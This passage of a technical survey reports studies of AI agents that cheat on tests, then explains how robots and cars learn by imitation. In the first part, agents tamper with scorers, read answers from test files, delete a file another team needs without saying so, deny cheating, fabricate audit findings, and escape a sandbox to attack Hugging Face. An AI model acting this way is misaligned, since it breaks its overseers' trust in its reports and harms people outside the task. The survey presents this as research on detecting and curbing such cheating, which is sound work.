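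In 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, devised a test for reward seeking. They trained a model on invented documents describing what its grader and another party, such as its users, each like, then checked whose wishes it followed. They did this with copies of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning, to see whether longer training made the model favor the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji reports trying to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model, and not finding the effect. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks may therefore not always produce reward seekers, though a result from one model isn't enough to tell how common they are.

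### How often current models cheat

The most direct comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives each of 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

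| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the models near the top and the last two is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

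These figures measure how often a model cheats in situations that Gray Swan designed, so they don't give the rate in everyday use. Other tests produce very different numbers. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity challenges. When given no instructions about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions. An earlier audit of the same benchmark by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The measured rate depends on the models, their instructions and how carefully researchers check the attempts.

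Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it. Human inspectors and AI judges can also miss cheating, so Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants loopholes in the tasks that a program can detect a model using. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but a model may also find others.

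Cheating on a test can also harm people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. Kouremetis found that a detailed warning, with a list of forbidden actions and the threat of automatic failure, cut the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's systems, so a prompt that forbids known tricks may push a model towards new ones.

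Developers can instead use a monitor to detect cheating during training, and penalise it. Hu and colleagues point out that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, because the specified objective is then to score well without being caught. Their alternative, GRAFT, lets the model learn from the cheats the monitor flags, but confines this learning to a separate set of parameters, which engineers remove after training. Removing them can also prevent cheats that the monitor missed, while the model keeps its skill at the intended task. So far the researchers have tested this only with small models and simple monitors.

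Changing the reward can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the model learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets without hidden bad behaviour to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. With both changes, a small model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model without this training.

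AI systems can now also develop such remedies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including flattery and deception. The best methods reduced the faults significantly, and did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents were optimising scores on public tests, so they could have found methods that improved only the scores. But the improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is good evidence that the methods did more than raise scores. The approach works only on faults that people already know how to measure, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no such test for flattery among those it used to decide whether to release GPT-4o's update.

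## Robots and cars trained on human demonstrations, from 2022

A robot learning to handle objects can't practise as freely as a language model, which can attempt a programming problem thousands of times without breaking anything. The robot's attempts take up equipment and people's time, and as Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026), a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. Scoring the attempts is also hard, because someone would have to write a program that can tell a neatly folded shirt from a crumpled one. Behaviour cloning doesn't require practice or a score, and it has become the standard way to teach robots manipulation, the handling of objects.

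The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a program records the camera images and the commands. In one popular design, the operator moves two small arms by hand and the robot's larger arms copy them. The recording contains the exact commands needed to move the robot, which a video of human hands lacks.

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues used this design in ACT, a method introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). ACT learned six difficult real-world tasks from about ten minutes of demonstrations each. It succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on some of them, such as opening a translucent condiment cup and slotting a battery into place.

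### Choosing between valid actions

People often do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of the demonstrators reach past a cup on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A network trained on squared error does best by predicting 0, which sends the arm into the cup. Predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1, while always going right gives $(0+4)/2=2$.

Chi, Feng and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Diffusion Policy*, using a technique from image generators:

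1. A program takes a demonstrated sequence of actions and adds random noise to it.
2. A network receives the noisy sequence, the noise level and the camera images, and learns to predict the noise.
3. In use, the robot starts with pure noise, and the network removes a little at a time until a usable sequence remains.

In the cup example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noisy value is 0.3. There is a 92% chance that this value started as +1, so removing the noise moves it towards the right-hand path. A value of −0.3 would move towards the left-hand path, and either path takes the arm around the cup.

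Chi and colleagues report that their method improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 12 tasks from four benchmarks. When a real robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, it succeeded in 95% of trials with the new method and 20% with the best alternative.

Keeping valid actions apart may not be the main reason for this success. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues note that diffusion policies rarely choose between clearly different actions in practice, and that their own did not. Both methods from 2023 also have the robot carry out several actions each time it looks.

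### Several actions at a time

This technique, called action chunking, trains a policy to predict the next $k$ actions from one observation $o_t$:

$$\pi(a_t,a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+k-1}\mid o_t).$$

The robot carries out some or all of the actions in a chunk before it looks again. It can go half a second to a second without reacting to anything, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Nearly every large robot policy since 2023 has used chunks, even though one would expect this delay to make a robot worse.

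Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunks can prevent the exponential growth in error that smooth imitators may suffer. Their main condition is that the machine is stable by itself. If two copies of it start a small distance apart and receive the same commands, the distance after $t$ steps must be at most

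$$C\rho^{\,t-1}\times(\text{distance at the start}), \qquad \rho<1.$$

A simplified example shows why chunks help. Suppose a cloned policy's reaction to each observation can make a deviation five times as large, and the deviation then shrinks by 10% per step until the next observation. With chunks of 10 steps, the deviation is multiplied by $5\times0.9^{10}\approx1.7$ per chunk, so it keeps growing. With chunks of 16 steps, the factor is about 0.93, so the deviation dies out. Zhang and colleagues prove that once chunks are long enough, the total error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task is. This guarantee doesn't hold if the robot predicts many actions but carries out only the first.

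Many robot arms come close to meeting the condition, because a fast built-in controller steadies the arm around whatever position the policy outputs. Unstable machines, such as a bicycle at walking pace, don't meet it. For these, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random errors to the expert's commands in some demonstrations, while recording the commands the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers, as ALVINN's shifted images did. On a simulated humanoid, this worked more reliably than DAgger, whose early policies performed so poorly that they reached unhelpful states.

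### Copying a person's pauses

Lazzati and colleagues looked for other explanations by testing a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an older image. They used 90 simulated manipulation tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, with 50 human demonstrations of each, and four harder tasks from another benchmark. The table compares the best setting of each method on LIBERO and three of the harder tasks:

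| Tasks | One action, current image | Chunks | One action, older image | One action, image of random age | Several chunking networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

On LIBERO, using an older image worked better than chunking, partly because people pause. In one task, the demonstrators reached for a drawer handle and stopped for a moment before pulling. If the pause lasts ten steps, the images hardly change, so a policy can't tell when the pause should end unless it uses an image from before the pause. Across the 90 tasks, the image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action best.

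Using an older image can also reduce compounding error, because the robot had made fewer mistakes when the image was taken. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, using older images reduces the worst-case growth in error as much as chunking does.

Chunks have a further benefit on the harder tasks. A network that predicts 20 actions at a time learns to predict each action from 20 different moments, so it works somewhat like 20 predictors. To test this, the researchers had the robot use, at each step, a prediction made at a randomly chosen recent moment. This nearly matched chunking on the harder tasks. Training several separate networks did even better, which supports the explanation. On three tasks with a real arm, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, a fixed delay did worse than chunking, but random delays matched it.

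These experiments used 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delays alone couldn't replace chunks, possibly because people adjust their movements only a few times a second.

Zeng and colleagues argue that carrying out long chunks of actions mainly makes up for a policy's short memory. They wrote automated experts for four simulated tasks. Some experts used only the current situation, while others, like people, also depended on the past. Policies that copied experts of the first kind generally did best when they looked again after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, correcting the policy's own mistakes in the style of DAgger changed the best chunk length much less than changing the expert did. Policies with a long enough memory no longer benefited from carrying out several actions at a time.

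Findings differ on how much this matters. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped. They also report that policies with a long memory usually perform very poorly, a problem related to causal confusion. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Zeng and colleagues used at least 200 demonstrations per task, and more data should help a network learn which parts of the past matter.

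### One policy for many tasks

Most early cloned policies learned a single task. In July 2023, Google announced RT-2, which Lee describes in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026) as a language model trained to generate robot actions directly. Researchers call such systems vision-language-action models because they take camera images and an instruction as input and output actions.

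The start-up Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7 in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that the model combines a four-billion-parameter language model with a smaller network that generates the movements. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model does as well as specialised versions on many dexterous tasks. It can also fold laundry with a robot that was never shown folding in the training data.

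Google DeepMind followed in November with a model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable of this kind. Teleoperation is slow, so some developers also train models on recordings of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person video.

Success rates on hard tests are still low. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, introduced a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones that test things like precision, memory and coping with clutter. Results on the simulated tasks come from *GreenWAM* (2026), *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) and *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026):

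| System | Training for these tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GreenWAM | Official training set | 10.5% |
| DM0.5 | Official training set | 19.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 22.5% |
| RoboDawn | None | 35.7% |
| RoboDawn | One demonstration | 47.2% |

GPT-6 Astra, a general language model with no robot training, controlled a robot's hand by looking at images and naming one target position at a time. It did better than every robot policy then listed, but almost never succeeded at tasks that need precision. RoboDawn, which transfers the abilities of a vision-language model to robot control, did better when allowed more commands. Given one demonstration, it succeeded 31.2% of the time with 60 commands and 47.2% with 240. The researchers attribute the improvement to its ability to recover from failures, which flawless demonstrations don't teach.

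Newer language models have quickly become better at robot tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every dedicated robot policy in its index. They do better on robot tasks than their coding scores would predict. Playground suspects that the developers trained them specifically for robots, but can't confirm this from its data. The models are slow and expensive. On RoboDojo's real robots, the best one fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Cloned policies may therefore remain useful for fast, repetitive work, even where a general model is more likely to succeed.

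A general model can also practise a task in simulation before a robot attempts it. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (2026), Rao describes a model that built a simulated copy of a pedal bin and used it to prepare a four-legged robot to open the real one and throw away cans.

### Correction and practice

The simplest way to improve a cloned policy is to collect demonstrations where it fails. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes this as the usual process among the company's partners, who record demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. Their problems included inside-out clothes and ingredients that fell off a scoop. Like DAgger, this process directs the expert's effort to situations the robot gets into.

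Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning in November 2025 with a model called π\*0.6. Its training combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who take over when the robot makes a mistake. A second network, the critic, estimates how many steps remain until success. Suppose it estimates 100, and ten steps later it estimates 70 instead of the expected 90. The robot is then 20 steps ahead, so a program labels those actions as good. The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and when the robot is working, the policy receives the "good" label as part of its input. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

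A critic can also help one policy improve at many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares three families of learning methods and finds that learning a critic matters most as the number of training tasks grows. But the robot may learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, as it could with any proxy.

### Rewards written by a language model

Walking robots usually learn in simulation from shaped rewards, as the humanoid that ran at commanded speeds did. People find it hard to demonstrate how each motor in a robot's leg should move, and a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Engineers often train robot hands in simulation too, when a task needs quick finger movements that are hard to teleoperate.

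In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write the rewards:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one, and a separate score measures how well each policy does the task.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes improved versions.

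The researchers repeated this process on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. They also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen by training it in stages.

This automates the trial and error that most human designers use, so it can have the same faults. The process keeps or discards rewards according to the separate score in step 2. If that score measures how far a robot moves but not whether it stays upright, the process may select a reward for diving forwards.

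### Teaching a car in its own traffic

Car makers can record huge numbers of demonstrations because people already drive every day. In open-loop training, the policy predicts what the driver did at each recorded moment. If its heading is always half a degree off, the measured error stays tiny, because each new moment starts with the car back where the human driver had it. When the policy drives a car at 15 metres per second, the same error puts the car 1.3 metres to one side after ten seconds, enough to leave its lane.

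In closed-loop training, the policy drives in a simulator and has to deal with the results of its own actions. Researchers from Waymo and Google used this approach in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022). They started with over 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and combined cloning with a simple reward for safe driving. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[\log\pi(a\mid s)].$$

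The first term favours actions that the critic $Q$ predicts will avoid failures such as collisions. The second is the log-loss objective from behaviour cloning, where $D$ contains the human driving and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to imitation. Imitation teaches the car to drive like other road users, which would be hard to write as a reward, and the first term teaches it to avoid crashes, which almost never appear in the recordings.

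Imitation alone did well in ordinary traffic, where it had many examples to learn from. In the most difficult scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. This is strong evidence that the two methods complement each other, but it comes from simulation. Many driving simulators replay the recorded movements of other cars, so those cars won't brake if the learner pulls out in front of them.

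### From the laboratory to the street

A cloned policy keeps acting in unfamiliar scenes unless engineers give it a way to stop. This is more dangerous when the policy commits to a chunk of several actions before observing its surroundings again. A delivery robot that moves at one metre per second and observes its surroundings once a second can travel a metre before it reacts to a child. Separate safety systems can stop it sooner, but only if they detect the danger.

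Failures can also go unnoticed. *Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. A policy that has learned only the usual sequence of movements may go on to wash and put away a cup it isn't holding. The researchers point out that even successful movements don't show that a cup is clean.

Cloned policies also copy bad habits, such as following other cars too closely. Corrections help only if the person giving them recognises the habit as bad.

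Even a high success rate can be too low for a robot to work alone. A robot that folds 200 items a day with 95% success will fail ten times a day. That many failures are a nuisance when the robot is folding laundry, but would be a disaster if it were carrying pans of hot oil.

Most of the evidence from robots at work comes from their developers. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a laundry ran autonomously 92% of the time, which would mean it needed help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Physical Intelligence also describes a wheel loader that fills a dump truck at a commercial site with nobody inside the machine, though someone may have been watching from outside. Most of the applications it describes ran the model over the internet, and some had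 connection problems. These examples show that cloned policies can do useful work, but they are successes selected by a developer, so they don't show how often such robots fail.

Driverless cars have a much longer public record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, and such crashes are so rare that the exact percentage is uncertain. The cars also rely on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and other safety software, so we can't infer from their record how safely a car trained only to imitate people would drive.
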